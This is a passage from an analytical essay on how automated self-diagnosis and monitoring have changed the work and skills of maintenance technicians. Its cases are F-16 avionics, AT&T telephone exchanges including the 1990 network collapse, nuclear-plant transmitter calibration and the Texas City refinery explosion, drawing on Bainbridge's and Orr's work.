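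The fall in parts ordered is still good evidence that the codes helped, because technicians who find the right board first have less need to order others. The trial did not test what the codes could do without technicians, but a program that followed the mismatched codes would have looked for a transmitter fault in a receiver.

### Fewer specialties, broader jobs

The Air Force also changed what each technician had to know. In May 1987 it merged three F-16 avionics specialties into one. Junior staff still trained in one of the three areas, but senior staff now had to cover all of them. Previously, a senior technician had covered one area on the F-15 and F-111 as well as the F-16, so the new job covered more areas but fewer aircraft.

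The U.S. Air Force's *F-16 Avionics Systems Specialist/Technician (AFSC 452X2) Training Requirements Analysis* (1992) lists "loss of expertise" first among the concerns technicians raised in interviews. Their most common complaint was that they had to work on too many systems to become proficient in all of them. Most also thought their courses taught more basic electronics than the job required. They may have been right about everyday work, but basic electronics is most useful when the written procedure fails.

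A larger merger is due to begin in 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Plan* describes a January 2025 memo with a plan to merge more than 50 aircraft maintenance specialties into seven. New recruits would start as generalists and specialize later, because about 20% of the tasks make up 80% of the work. The Air Force argues that this frees experienced people for difficult jobs, and a few would eventually become experts on an entire aircraft. The risk is that technicians will start learning to diagnose faults years later than they do now, and some will have left the Air Force by then.

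### Was self-test the cause?

The timing suggests that self-test alone was not enough to close the shops. The F-16 had built-in test by 1981, yet its shops were busy, partly with boxes that self-tests had wrongly flagged as faulty. The large planned cuts came more than a decade later, after the Cold War ended and budgets shrank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Little Lower on a Little Less* reports that the Air Force lost 30,000 enlisted people in one year in the late 1980s, two-thirds of them strictly for financial reasons.

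Reliability also mattered a great deal. Abell, Kirkwood and colleagues (1988), in *The Cost and Performance Implications of Reliability Improvements in the F-16A/B Aircraft*, found that a more reliable F-16 would need fewer maintainers at its bases, whether or not it could diagnose itself. Flint and Fox quote a rule, with no mention of self-test, that the Air Force's transport command used to decide which equipment needed a shop. A component needed no shop if it ran for more than 3,500 hours between failures, and kept its shop if it ran for less than 2,000.

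Better avionics tests cannot explain why Two Level Maintenance also covered 13 types of aircraft engine. The Air Force later took three of these types out of the program because they were less reliable than expected. In 1988 and 1989, an expected shortage of depot funds moved work in the opposite direction, with Air Force bases taking on some of the depots' tasks, according to GAO's *Aircraft Depot Maintenance*.

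Self-test did make the closures more practical. Without a shop nearby, flight-line technicians who can't tell good boxes from bad ones will send both to a distant depot, and GAO lists better unit-level diagnosis among the program's needs. Most likely, reliability and budgets drove the cuts, and self-test made them look safe. Vendors' contracts then made some of the cuts hard to reverse.

None of these records measures skill directly. The Air Force counted posts, but a technician can keep working after their post is cut, and a trainee can replace an expert without changing the count. No-fault-found rates depend on the equipment and test stations as well as the technicians. A better measure would be how long technicians take to find a deliberately planted fault, but according to the 1992 training analysis, instructors rarely planted faults even for teaching because it often meant breaking a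 working aircraft.

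## What happened to telephone exchange technicians?

By 1965, the first large electronic telephone exchange could find a faulty unit, switch to a spare and keep connecting calls, usually before any caller noticed. This went further than an F-16 of the early 1980s, which could report a faulty box but needed someone to swap it. Technicians still replaced the exchange's faulty parts, but they had much less to work out for themselves.

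### From moving parts to electronics

Electromechanical exchanges connected calls with moving relays and switches. A technician could see a switch stick or hear it hesitate, then clean its contacts or adjust its springs. Much of this skill was what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technology and Labor in Five Industries* (1979), the work required extensive mechanical ability but only a basic knowledge of electrical circuits.

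Electronic exchanges gave technicians little to see or hear, and a single fault could do much more harm than in older ones. AT&T, whose Bell System then ran most American telephones, called its new exchange the No. 1 electronic switching system (No. 1 ESS). *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan* (1964) explains that it concentrated control far more than earlier exchanges had, so it needed to detect trouble almost instantly, before many calls were affected. A bad switch in an older exchange might spoil a few calls, but one failed component in the new one's processor could have stopped the whole exchange. The designers allowed it two hours of downtime in 40 years and wanted telephone companies to be able to leave it unattended for long periods.

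AT&T had tried out a self-diagnosing exchange in Morris, Illinois, from November 1960. *Automatic Trouble Diagnosis of Complex Logic Circuits* (1962) says that ordinary telephone craftsmen had to be able to maintain the equipment because exchanges could not be concentrated in a few places. Time magazine reported more bluntly that the engineer Sin Hsuin Tsiang had made the exchange diagnose itself "to avoid employing human troubleshooters".

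### How No. 1 ESS dealt with a fault

Two processors, called central controls, ran the exchange. Both carried out the same program in step, but only the active one operated the rest of the equipment, while the other stood by. The exchange also held two copies of its programs and of its data on current calls.

Every 5.5 millionths of a second, special circuits compared two pieces of data in one control with the same two pieces in the other. A mismatch interrupted call handling and started a fault-recognition program.

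The mismatch did not show which control was wrong, so both ran short tests with known answers, such as adding zero to zero. The first tests covered only the circuits near the mismatch. If both controls passed, the program recorded a temporary error and went back to handling calls. If such errors became frequent, it ran a fuller check.

An active control that failed a test handed over to the standby. If the standby failed, the active control disconnected it. Some faults could stop the active control from handing over, so a separate timer forced a change after 40 milliseconds. If that did not work, emergency circuits tried combinations of controls, program memories and connecting cables one at a time. Each combination had to run a test program with only one correct path, and the circuits rejected any that strayed from it for more than 0.7 milliseconds.

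The exchange ran its diagnosis later, in 10-millisecond slices between other jobs. By then it had a healthy control to compare with the faulty one. The diagnostic program ran up to 20 groups of tests, which gave about 2,000 bits of results, and printed a much shorter number on a teletypewriter. The technician looked up this number in a printed dictionary to find which circuit card or cards to replace. A red lamp showed which unit was out of service. The technician turned off the unit's power, changed the card and turned the power back on. The exchange then retested the unit and, if it passed, turned off the lamp.

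AT&T kept this approach in later exchanges. *1A Processor* (1977) describes a successor that usually detected a fault and rearranged itself within a few milliseconds, without affecting calls.

### What the dictionary left out

Unlike the Air Force's instructors, Bell's engineers planted thousands of faults, but they did so to compile the dictionary, not to train technicians. They put in one fault at a time and recorded the test results. Toy (1978) says in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* that they planted more than 50,000 faults at Morris. For No. 1 ESS, they planned about 200,000 in the central control alone.

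The Morris dictionary had about 1,200 pages. When engineers planted faults to see how well it worked, 60% gave results that exactly matched an entry, and another 16% could be found with some awkward rules. Technicians could not look up the remaining quarter or so. Test results could depend on what was in the memory when the fault occurred, and on small differences in components and voltages between exchanges.

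Real faults were probably harder to diagnose than the ones the engineers had planted, which were single faults that stayed in place. With real faults, two parts might fail together, or one might fail only now and then. The designers of No. 1 ESS arranged the dictionary entries so that a technician could find the closest match when there was no exact one. They also expected some marginal faults to escape the diagnostic programs. A technician could then run a program repeatedly on the standby equipment and watch the signals with an oscilloscope. This required knowing what the circuit should be doing, which the dictionary gave technicians little reason to learn.

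### Why repair still mattered

A duplicate protects the exchange only until it fails too, so much depends on how quickly someone repairs the first unit. If the two units fail independently, the formula that Toy gives amounts to:

average time between double failures ≈ (average time between failures of one unit)² ÷ (2 × repair time)

The designers wanted each central control to run for 1,200 hours between failures and assumed a repair would take two hours. Both controls would then be down at the same time about once in 41 years, for about an hour. A single control with the same failure rate and repair time would be down for more than 580 hours in 40 years.

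If repairs took eight hours instead of two, double failures would happen about once every ten years and last four times as long, so total downtime would be 16 times as high. The designers knew that getting someone to an unattended exchange could take hours. Their plan called for fewer technicians, but those technicians had to arrive quickly and replace the right card.

Toy attributes 20% of processor downtime to hardware and 15% to software. The largest share, 35%, came from failures of the self-repair system, in which the exchange did not notice a fault or could not put together a working combination of units.

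The remaining 30% came from human error, such as pulling a card out of the working processor while repairing the spare. Toy concludes that exchanges should need fewer manual operations, which would have prevented some of these mistakes. But he writes that when No. 1 ESS was new, the inexperience of maintenance staff "contributed heavily" to its outages. Technicians who perform fewer manual operations gain less experience, so his remedy could make the remaining operations riskier.

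### Fewer hours of work, then fewer jobs

By 1978, electronic exchanges served about a quarter of American telephones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that they were reducing the need for maintenance, by up to two-thirds in long-distance switching. The two-thirds figure came from a January 1976 trade newspaper article about a switch at Illinois Bell. AT&T introduced electronic long-distance switching that year, so the figure can hardly reflect much operating experience.

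The Bureau did not expect technicians to lose their jobs as a result. It projected that the number of craft workers in the industry, including exchange technicians, would grow by 27% between 1976 and 1985, because people were making many more calls. Long-distance calls had been increasing by 9% a year. At that rate they would triple in about 13 years, which would cancel out a two-thirds cut in the work needed per call.

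The large cuts came after 1984, when the US government's antitrust case broke up the Bell System. Keefe and Batt (1997), in *The United States*, report that AT&T then eliminated nearly 150,000 union-represented jobs, or 60% of the total. The regional telephone companies that split off from it cut 158,281 jobs from their regulated businesses by 1992, or 28%. These figures cover operators, clerks and line workers as well as exchange technicians. Keefe and Batt describe companies facing new competition that centralized their network operations to cut costs. As with the avionics shops, automation made it easier to do without technicians, but it was not the main source of pressure to cut them.

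### Exchanges without staff

Centralizing was possible because an electronic exchange could report its faults over a wire. Even the 1964 plan allowed for a second maintenance teletypewriter in another building. By the late 1970s, AT&T was linking exchanges to control centres. Staff there could watch the alarms of several exchanges from a console and step in when necessary, but someone still had to drive out to change a card.

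Centralising maintenance could help technicians build skill. If a fault occurs once every ten years in each exchange, a technician who looks after one exchange may see it three or four times in a career. Staff at a centre that looks after 50 exchanges would see it about five times a year. But they know only what the exchange reports, and the person who changes the card may never learn what was wrong with it.

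In AT&T's long-distance network, staff who could not solve a problem passed it up a chain of command. *A Communication Switch Maintenance Expert System* notes that many problems reached the top of this chain even though people lower down could have solved them. This wasted the best experts' time and gave everyone else less practice.

### Did the work become more skilled or less?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that exchange maintenance was becoming more technical. Technicians no longer needed mechanical skills, but they had more responsibility and had to understand computer-based systems and basic programming concepts.

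Other jobs in the same report were becoming simpler. The test desk, one of the top craft positions, required experience both inside exchanges and on the lines outside. Its workers tested lines and switching equipment to find the faults that customers had reported. A new computerized tester would do about 60% of this work, and a clerk could operate it. The Bureau expected the position to disappear.

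The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes "four decades of rising skills" in telecommunications. The share of workers with at least a four-year degree rose from 8.3% in the 1970s to 44.7% in 2016–2019. The workforce also aged, which the institute takes as a sign of greater experience.

*Work & Technology in Telephone*, an article by a New York Telephone worker in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, gives a very different account. In 1971 and 1972, 38,000 of the company's craft and clerical workers went on strike for more than seven months. The writer says the strike reflected their confidence in the skill, autonomy and initiative they used at work. The workers lost the strike, and over the following decade they also "lost a good deal of our pride, confidence, skills, autonomy, jobs". The writer blames this partly on how the company reorganized work around new technology.

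These accounts can all be true because they describe different things. The Bureau described what exchange jobs required. The Economic Policy Institute measured the age and schooling of everyone in the industry, including managers and sales staff. Its averages can rise without any worker learning more. For example, if an office has 100 workers, 20 with degrees, and lays off 50 switchboard operators without degrees, the share with degrees doubles to 40%. Switchboard operators did almost disappear over this period, and degrees became more common across the American workforce.

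The Dissent article described how much workers could decide for themselves, as well as what they knew. It is one person's view, from the losing side of a bitter strike, but the test desk is a good example of the kind of loss the writer had in mind. Exchange technicians probably needed less judgement for everyday repairs, most of which consisted of looking up a number and changing a card. The few faults that were not in the dictionary probably required a deeper knowledge of electronics and software than the old exchanges had. None of the three sources measured how well technicians could find such faults.

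### An expert system for the remaining faults

Manufacturers knew that built-in diagnosis still missed some faults. In 1988 the Japanese company NEC had an expert system called SHOOTX, a program that imitates the way a human specialist reasons, for such faults in its NEAX61 exchanges. Wada, Koseki and Nishida (1988) say in *An expert system architecture for switching system diagnosis* that SHOOTX helped inexperienced technicians find and repair these faults.

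SHOOTX used a simplified model of how signals flow through the exchange. If a certain kind of call fails, the fault should lie somewhere along that call's path, and a call that succeeds rules out some of the parts on its path. Wada and colleagues modelled the program on the methods of human experts. A program that reasons only from the exchange's design can be built without interviewing experts, but it searches for faults less efficiently because it lacks their experience.

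NEC probably built SHOOTX because, more than 20 years after No. 1 ESS, exchanges still had faults that the built-in tests missed and only an expert could find, and many of the technicians sent to fix them were not experts. A program like this could help those technicians, but building one required experts whose knowledge it could copy.

### The collapse of 15 January 1990

At 2:25 p.m. on Monday 15 January 1990, managers at AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster, New Jersey, began to see warning signals from all over the long-distance network. For the next nine hours, almost half of the calls made through AT&T failed. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper based mainly on press reports, puts the number of failed calls at more than 50 million and AT&T's own losses at more than $60 million.

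The network had 114 large electronic switches. If one went out of service, the others were meant to route calls around it. The trouble began when a routine self-test on a switch in New York showed that it was close to its load limit. The switch sent a message that it would take no more calls and reset itself, which took four seconds. Then it began sending the signals for calls that had built up.

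When the first of these signals reached another switch, the switch began updating its records to show that New York was working again. A second signal arrived less than ten milliseconds later, before the update finished. The software should have kept the second signal waiting, but because of a programming error it overwrote data that the switch needed.

The switch detected the damage, turned to its backup processor and began to reset itself. Another pair of closely spaced signals then caused the same damage in the backup, and the whole switch shut down. When it recovered, it sent out its backlog of signals, which shut down other switches in the same way, and the cycle continued throughout the network.

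AT&T had introduced the error in early December, in an update meant to process some messages faster. The software was written in the language C, in which the command "break" makes a program leave a section of code early. Here it made the program leave a larger section than intended, so the program skipped the step that set where a message's details should go, and the next step put them in the wrong place. The update had passed AT&T's tests and run through the busy Christmas season without trouble.

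Redundancy did not help because all 114 switches and their backups had the same software. No. 1 ESS's method of comparing two processors would not have caught this common-cause failure either. It can reveal a broken part, but two processors that run the same faulty program in step will produce the same results. An auditor who tested any one switch that morning would have found sound hardware, a working self-test and a backup ready to take over.

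The managers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. A team of 100 technicians then worked backwards through the network's data and traced the trouble to the New York switch and the software. But the network became stable only at about 11:30 at night, when there were few enough calls. Finding the cause and restoring the service were separate problems, and in Burke's account the service recovered largely because traffic fell.

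The collapse is therefore good evidence that a self-repairing network needs people who understand how its parts affect each other, but weaker evidence that they can rescue it quickly. More technicians of the old kind would not have helped much, since there was no sticking switch to hear and no bad card to replace. The team needed records of what had happened, some accurate to within a few milliseconds, and had to know what the software should have done.

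Burke's lessons are mostly for designers. He recommends a stricter programming language and switches that can handle small problems without shutting down. Both might well have prevented this collapse, but people would still have needed to diagnose faults, because AT&T was already very careful about reliability and had still not foreseen this one.

### Who can maintain the old digital exchanges?

The digital exchanges that replaced No. 1 ESS are now old themselves. AT&T's 5ESS entered service in 1982, and some are still running in 2026. A technician who learned to maintain one in 1985, at age 25, is now about 66.

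American job statistics do not show how many exchange experts are still working, because they group them with people who install equipment in customers' homes. For this combined group, installers and repairers of telecommunications equipment, the Economic Policy Institute counts 138,980 workers in 2019, almost as many as the 142,150 in 2003, although the industry lost more than a third of its jobs in that time.

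Telephone companies can also ask the manufacturer for help. Alcatel-Lucent's *5ESS Switch System Recovery*, a manual for restoring a failed exchange, gives the number of a 24-hour support line. Nokia, which bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016, now has to decide how long to keep experts on a product with fewer and fewer users. A telephone company that has let its own experts go has little control over that decision.

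Some companies are trying to record what their technicians know before they leave or forget it. NTT's *Learning from Maintenance operator's Know-how, Quickly Finding Fault Points* (2024) describes the Japanese telephone company's research on software that watches how maintenance staff handle faults every day to learn which faults set off which alarms. The software recommends repairs based on what worked before. Unlike Bell's printed dictionary, it can adapt to each network and keep learning. But it learns from faults people have already handled, so someone still has to solve each new kind of fault the first time.

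## What happened to instrument technicians in industrial plants?

A telephone exchange could test its processors with sums whose answers were known in advance, but a pressure gauge in a refinery or power station has no known value to be checked against, because the true pressure is what it is meant to measure. Someone has to compare it with a more accurate instrument. Instrument technicians did this for most of the twentieth century, and in nuclear power the regulator has had to explain in writing how much of this work a plant may stop doing.

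### What calibration involves

Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known values from a more accurate standard. A transmitter, for example, measures something such as pressure and sends the reading to the control room as an electric current. If it covers 0 to 200 bar with a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, it should produce 12 milliamps at 100 bar. To check this, the technician shuts the transmitter off from the pipe, applies 100 bar with a pump and a test gauge, and reads the current. If the current is 12.16 milliamps, the control room has been seeing 102 bar when the pressure was 100.

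The technician writes down this "as-found" error, adjusts the transmitter, and writes down the "as-left" error that remains. The as-found error shows how wrong the instrument was while people were relying on it. A laboratory checks the test gauge against a more accurate standard, which is checked against an even more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. Engineers call this chain of comparisons traceability.

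While walking through the plant to reach a transmitter, a technician might also hear a valve leaking, feel that a pipe was colder than it should be, or see corrosion on the thin line connecting a transmitter to its pipe. Someone who calibrated the same instruments every year could learn which ones drifted in cold weather. None of this was part of the procedure, so a company that cut the visits could easily overlook what else it was losing.

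### From compressed air to self-validating sensors

In the mid-twentieth century most plants used pneumatic instruments, which sent readings as air pressure through thin tubes. Technicians could hear a leak, clean a blocked nozzle and watch the levers move. Electronic instruments gradually replaced pneumatic ones, and from the mid-1970s distributed control systems let operators use networked computers to run a plant from screens in a central room. In the 1980s manufacturers added microprocessors to transmitters. These "smart" transmitters could correct for temperature, report some of their own faults and accept new settings over a wire, so technicians had fewer reasons to visit them.

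In the early 1990s Manus Henry and David Clarke, engineers at Oxford University, went further and proposed a self-validating sensor. It reports its best estimate of the measurement, the uncertainty of that estimate, and a status showing how it got that estimate. A working thermometer might report 80 degrees, give or take half a degree. If it detects a fault it can partly correct for, it might report 80 degrees, give or take three, and mark the value "blurred". If it has no usable signal, it projects from past readings and marks the value "blind".

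A sensor that reports its uncertainty is much more useful than a fault light, because an operator can decide whether an error of three degrees matters. But the sensor calculates that uncertainty from the faults its designers considered. If sludge blocks the line between a pipe and a pressure sensor, the sensor may accurately measure the pressure of the trapped fluid and report a small uncertainty, even though the pressure in the pipe is different.

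### What mill operators lost and gained

The best-known study of the move to the control room, Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), is about the operators who run the process, not the technicians who maintain its instruments. Zuboff, a social psychologist, interviewed workers in the 1980s at American pulp and paper mills that were installing computer controls.

Before the change, operators judged pulp by its feel and smell. One worker could tell the condition of paper coming off a roller from the static electricity in his hair. Zuboff called this action-centred skill, because people learned and used it through physical work. In the control room they had only numbers. Many felt cut off from the process and did not trust that a valve had moved when the screen showed it had.

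Some workers also came to understand the process better. On the plant floor, each had known one part of it well, and the screens now showed them how a change in one part affected the others. Zuboff called the ability to reason from such data "intellective skill." At one mill, operators with up-to-date cost figures found ways to save money that managers had missed. Gaining this skill depended heavily on managers giving workers the data, along with the training and authority to use it.

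Zuboff's interviews are good evidence of how the work changed, but they did not measure how well anyone could find a fault. The operators who learned to read the screens had spent years on the plant floor and could picture the equipment that a reading came from. It is much less clear that someone who started in the control room would come to understand the readings as well.

### Calibrating only the transmitters that drift

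American nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated their safety transmitters when they shut down to refuel, every 18 to 24 months. In plant records, only about 10% of the transmitters that technicians calibrated needed adjusting.

In 2000 the NRC, the nuclear regulator, approved a way to avoid the unnecessary calibrations, subject to 14 conditions. Shumaker writes in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive, and did not adopt the method. In 2020 Shumaker's employer AMS, which sells the technology, asked the NRC to approve a new version.

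The method, called online monitoring, relies on nuclear plants having several transmitters that measure the same thing. Software averages their readings and flags any transmitter that strays too far from the average. If four transmitters read 154.9, 155.0, 155.1 and 156.4 bar, the average is 155.35 and the last one is 1.05 bar above it. Technicians would then need to calibrate only that one at the next shutdown. ByteDance's Minder uses much the same logic to find a faulty computer.

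The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites earlier studies that listed 35 ways the transmitters could fail. Monitoring for drift could detect 31 of them. The other four were changes in the thickness of the fluid inside each of three types of transmitter, and blocked holes in one type. The NRC noted that ordinary calibration does not test for these either.

The Sizewell B plant in England ran online monitoring and manual calibration at the same time, so their results could be compared directly. The two agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that turned out to need no adjustment. In about 0.5%, technicians found a bad transmitter that monitoring had missed.

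The 0.5% understates how often monitoring missed a bad transmitter, because it is a share of all calibrations, most of which were of healthy transmitters. If 10% of Sizewell's transmitters needed adjusting, as in the American records, monitoring would have missed one bad transmitter in 20, and about two-thirds of its alarms would have been false. False alarms do little harm, since each leads only to a calibration the plant would have done anyway under the old schedule. Missed faults matter more, and AMS's *RAI Responses* (2021) includes a question from the NRC about a few transmitters that had drifted in the unsafe direction.

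AMS argued that the misses were acceptable because manual calibration would have introduced more errors. This is plausible, given how often maintenance causes faults in aircraft. But AMS also attributed most of the disagreements in its wider data to possible mistakes in the manual calibrations. Trusting the manual result only when it agrees with monitoring biases the comparison in favour of monitoring. A third measurement of the disputed transmitters would have been a fairer test.

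### What the regulator kept

NRC was most concerned that all the transmitters in a group might drift together. If all four in the example read 1.4 bar too high, none would stand out. AMS had found no case of this in data on hundreds of transmitters, or in many years of operation at Sizewell B. NRC accepted the method in a final evaluation dated 11 August 2021, but as a "backstop", technicians must still calibrate at least one transmitter in each group by hand at a set interval. This gives some protection against shared drift and keeps the group traceable to an outside standard.

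Monitoring also can't check a transmitter at pressures the reactor doesn't reach. In normal operation, the pressure may never come near the level at which the safety system has to act, so a transmitter that is accurate every day can still be wrong in an emergency. The plant has to show that accuracy within the monitored range is sufficient evidence of accuracy outside it. If it can't, that transmitter stays on the old schedule. Plants must also keep testing separately whether each instrument channel works.

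The NRC also noticed that many plants had already stopped testing how quickly their transmitters respond, often reasoning that regular calibration would reveal the same problems. A plant that now stops regular calibration has to check whether that argument still holds. An auditor who looked at each change separately could approve both and miss that the first relied on the calibration that the second ended.

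The new version has had more users than the old one. AMS reports approvals for six reactors and applications for 11 more. It also estimates that a typical large plant with four cooling loops can avoid about 100 transmitter calibrations per fuel cycle.

Technicians need not lose much experience of faults this way. Suppose a plant has 100 transmitters in groups of four, calibrates one from each group at every refuelling, and gets the same results from monitoring as in the Sizewell example. Technicians would do about 45 calibrations instead of 100, but would still see nearly all of the ten bad transmitters. They would mostly lose practice on healthy ones. That practice teaches people what normal looks like, but uneventful calibrations are probably a poor way to learn diagnosis.

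### Letting the safety system test itself

Transmitters feed a protection system, which shuts down the reactor if readings cross set limits. In March 2019, Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System* asked the NRC to drop the requirement for several manual tests of this system at Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors then under construction in Georgia. The NRC issued the amendment that November. Westinghouse, which makes the system, then sought approval for a method that other plants could use.

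| Manual test | What staff do | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compare readings from channels that measure the same thing | Continuous automatic comparison |
| Channel operational test | Send a test signal through a channel and check its alarm and shutdown settings | Self-diagnostics that look for faults in the electronics |
| Actuation logic test | Try combinations of inputs and check the system's decision | Self-diagnostics, with manual tests for any parts they do not cover |
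| Response time test | Time the whole chain from sensor to valve or breaker | A fixed allowance for the digital part, with the rest still timed |

Westinghouse's *Comments on Draft Safety Evaluation for WCAP-18461* (2020) reproduces NRC's reasoning about when a plant can drop a manual test. The plant must list which components the test covers, how each component can fail, and which self-diagnostic would detect each failure. The self-diagnostics must cover every failure the test would have found. On this basis, NRC's staff judged self-diagnostics "more effective and timelier" than manual tests. That is reasonable for electronics, where a new fault could otherwise stay hidden until the next manual test.

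The comparison still depends on someone's list of failures. Southern Nuclear's supporting documents argue that "software does not degrade", so testing it means checking that the code has not changed and is running. The software that brought down AT&T's network in 1990 would have passed both checks. A manual test might also have missed that error, but a person who tries unusual combinations of inputs has some chance of finding a mistake that was there from the start.

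NRC also considered what would happen if the self-diagnostics failed. Automatic functions monitor them, but NRC wanted people to check as well, because a failure of those functions might otherwise go undetected. Plants have to describe how they will do this, for example through operators' rounds and monthly reports in which an engineer reviews the system's faults and errors. Someone therefore has to know enough to recognise a suspicious log, but NRC's evaluation does not explain how an engineer who no longer performs the tests would acquire that knowledge.

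Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning, because Westinghouse treats many details of its diagnostics as trade secrets. In 16 of its 30 comments on the draft, Westinghouse asked NRC to mark more passages as proprietary.

Technicians still do manual work at both ends of the system. They calibrate the sensors, up to the point where the signal becomes digital. At Vogtle, staff also send a signal to certain valves every 24 months and check that each one moves to the right position. But they never had to learn the discarded tests on these two reactors, because NRC dropped those tests before the reactors started up. The plant could therefore lack the skill without anyone there having lost it, although some staff may have learned similar tests elsewhere.

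NRC was more cautious about a newer Westinghouse system. Its February 2026 evaluation, *Westinghouse eVinci*, stresses that self-diagnostics would replace manual tests but that the legal duty to test remains. NRC accepted the general method but called the proposed changes to plants' test rules "premature" because Westinghouse had not yet fully developed or tested the equipment. The two also disagreed about where one test should begin. Westinghouse wanted to start at the system's input board, which would leave out any wiring and connections before it, while NRC's standard definition starts as close to the sensor as practicable.

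Once the first such system has passed review, the NRC does not expect to examine the detailed design of later copies unless they differ appreciably. This avoids repeated work, but it also gives NRC staff fewer chances to practise such reviews.

### The level gauge at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that operators starting up a distillation tower had pumped in liquid for about three hours without letting any out. By the early afternoon the liquid was about 158 feet deep, but the level transmitter showed that it was less than eight feet deep and falling.

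The transmitter measured the liquid level only at the bottom of the tower, by how strongly the liquid pushed up on a weight. Once liquid covered the weight completely, adding more didn't change the reading. But the liquid was getting hotter and less dense, so it pushed up less and the indicated level fell. Technicians had calibrated the transmitter with an outdated figure for the liquid's density. A self-test of the electronics and a technician comparing the settings with the old data sheet could both have found nothing wrong.

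Other checks might have exposed the error. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass, a window that shows the level directly, was too dirty to read. Operators could have compared the flow into the tower with the flow out, but the control system showed them on different screens. Instrument technicians had come to check the alarms before the startup, but supervisors turned them away for lack of time, and the paperwork recorded the checks as complete.

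The Board blamed cost-cutting, poor maintenance, weak training, fatigue and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It criticised BP for preparing its operators poorly for abnormal situations, but did not find that automation had eroded their skills or those of the technicians. The accident is better evidence that people can know how to check a plant's instruments and still not be allowed to.

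### Fewer visits, broader jobs

US job statistics have no single category for instrument technicians, so they cannot show how many jobs the trade has lost. Its members are counted in several groups, such as electronics repairers and valve repairers, and calibration technicians got a separate category only in 2018. Judging by job titles, the trade seems to have partly merged with electrical work. Many plants now employ "electrical and instrumentation" technicians, who look after motors and power supplies as well as transmitters. The risk, as with the merged F-16 specialties, is that these technicians have too many systems to master.

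Online monitoring is unlikely to eliminate the need for instrument technicians in nuclear plants. AMS says a plant can avoid 100 calibrations. If each took two technicians a full day, avoiding them would save a little more than half of one full-time job over an 18-month fuel cycle. Plants do most of this work during refuelling shutdowns, when they bring in contractors, so the first people to lose practice may be specialists who travel from plant to plant.

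## How is diagnostic skill lost, and how fast?

Counts of posts, jobs and calibrations do not show whether the technicians who stayed could still find a fault. Researchers have measured skill more directly in pilots, doctors and programmers, and much of their work tests an argument from 1983.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who run industrial plants and aircraft, but most of its reasoning also applies to the people who repair them. It argues that designers automate whatever is easiest to specify and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. People rarely have to take over, but when they do, they need more skill than usual because the plant is already malfunctioning.

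The easy work that automation takes over also gave operators practice. Bainbridge says that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Without practical exercises, they will not understand or remember much classroom teaching. An experienced operator may therefore have lost much of their skill after years of watching an automatic system.

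At first this does little harm, because an automated plant's first supervisors used to run it by hand. Bainbridge mentions a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A company that judges its automation by the first ten years is therefore judging it while its supervisors are more skilled than their successors will be.

Supervising an automated system does not preserve diagnostic skill either. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

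Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. Training also has limits, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators can practise general strategies for unfamiliar problems, but many companies train them to follow written procedures and then rely on them to handle whatever the procedures don't cover.

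The paper presents an argument and few measurements. It makes an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. The danger is therefore greatest where machines rarely fail, or where software deals with the frequent faults. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that faster and more reliable technology had not removed the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents, and add that someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill.

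### Three ways to lose a skill

A person's skill fades when they stop practising it. A workforce can also lose a skill when experts who are as good as ever leave and nobody has learned to do what they did. Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's ability to do something it once did, usually through departures and disuse. It can happen even when every individual's skill is intact, for example if two people who used to solve hard problems together now work in different cities.

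These losses happen at different speeds, and a test for one can miss the others. Suppose a company has 100 people who can diagnose a certain machine, 8% of those remaining leave each year, and it trains nobody. It has about 43 left after ten years and 19 after 20. If the company tested those 19, it might find nothing wrong, since they would probably have more experience than the original 100 had on average.

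Rebuilding can take decades after a company decides to start. Suppose it takes ten years to become an expert, each expert can teach one apprentice at a time, and every apprentice finishes. If the company begins training in year 20, its 19 experts take on 19 apprentices. Ten years later, about eight of the teachers remain, so the company has 27 experts. At this rate, getting back to 100 takes 40 to 50 years. If each expert could teach two apprentices at a time, it would take about 20 years.

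A company can sometimes hire experts from elsewhere, but not if its competitors made the same cuts. Spending more does not help much either if there are too few teachers. Once the last teacher has gone, apprentices can learn only from the machine and documents, and documents alone were not enough for the laser builders Collins studied.

### What technicians tell each other

In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers in customers' offices, and he later described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The technicians had manuals, but according to the publishing site Books in Progress, they solved their most baffling problems by discussing them. The most useful parts of these discussions were what the technicians called war stories, which told how someone had traced a bewildering fault to its cause.

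In one story that Orr recorded, Xerox had redesigned a circuit board so that electrical arcing elsewhere in the machine would no longer burn it out. The machine now crashed instead, and when it restarted it displayed an error code that pointed to the power supply. Manuals written before the redesign could not have described this problem. A technician who trusted the code could search the power supply for a long time and find nothing, but one who had heard the story would know to test the part that was arcing.

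Orr treated repair as a relationship between technicians, customers and machines. Customers see a machine fail and may have helped cause the failure, so a technician has to know how to question them and how much of what they say to believe.

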